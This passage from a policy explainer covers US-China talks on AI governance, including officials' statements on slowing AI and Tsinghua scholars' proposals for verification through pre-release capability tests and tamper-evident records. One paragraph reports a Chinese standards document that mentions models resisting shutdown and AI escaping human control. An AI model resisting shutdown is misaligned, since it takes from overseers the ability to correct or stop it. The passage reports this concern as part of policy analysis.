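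American experts disagree about what to do next. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing", starting with incidents that are already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He preferred to discuss standards and principles. These would be easier to agree on, but a closed state could accept them without giving a rival anything to check.

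### What do Chinese officials and scholars say?

Chinese officials talk about controlling AI more readily than about slowing it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all supported slowing AI down. Asked about this, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In a fuller answer the next day, Guo called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control and for the United Nations to lead, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Neither answer committed China to slowing down or ruled it out.

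Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding the technology back. With government advisers saying this in public, a sudden announcement of a slowdown would surprise foreign governments, and they would probably ask what had changed.

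Other Chinese statements show serious concern about losing control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a September document from TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, which warns that AI's self-improvement might exceed human anticipation and control and covers reports of models resisting shutdown. MIRI wants an international halt and selected these statements as encouraging signs, so they may not represent official opinion as a whole. They do suggest a motive for slowing down that a rival could believe, since a government that feared losing control of AI would want to hold back for its own sake.

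Chinese scholars have written more openly about verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues that the United States and China should not wait for trust, because Cold War rivals used seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections to verify arms control without trusting each other. Dong accepts that Washington will find a Chinese safety promise unconvincing without outside checks. But Dong also says that Beijing cannot separate safety tests based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and accuses American institutions of using safety standards to protect their own firms. Verification would therefore have to be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

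Dong's proposals include outside tests of a model's dangerous abilities before release and tamper-evident records of what a deployed model did. These would not by themselves prove a slowdown, because a state could pass every test while training larger models as fast as it could. But tamper-evident records could also help verify a training cap, and Dong supports methods that prove a fact to outsiders without exposing a model's parameters or data.

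Xiao, deputy director of the same Tsinghua center, recommends starting with emergency contacts at government agencies and a technical working group that meets regularly. Xiao also criticizes Beijing for not publishing clear goals for the AI dialogue, which has let Washington set much of the agenda. The two scholars' articles show that a Chinese scholar can publicly discuss outside verification and criticize the government's approach to the talks, but two scholars at one university, writing in English, cannot speak for China's security services.

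In their joint paper of 24 November, Shih and colleagues examine how to turn broad goals into specific claims that another country could check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, mathematical or technical proof, and computing infrastructure. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, had already concluded that verification research may be suitable for rivals to work on together, with less risk of sharing sensitive information than some other safety research.

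This research needs engineers from both countries to work together in person and attack each other's designs. Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and wants them to be able to take part without fearing trouble over later travel. Meeting in a third country would help, and so would a promise from both governments not to hold attendance against visa applicants.
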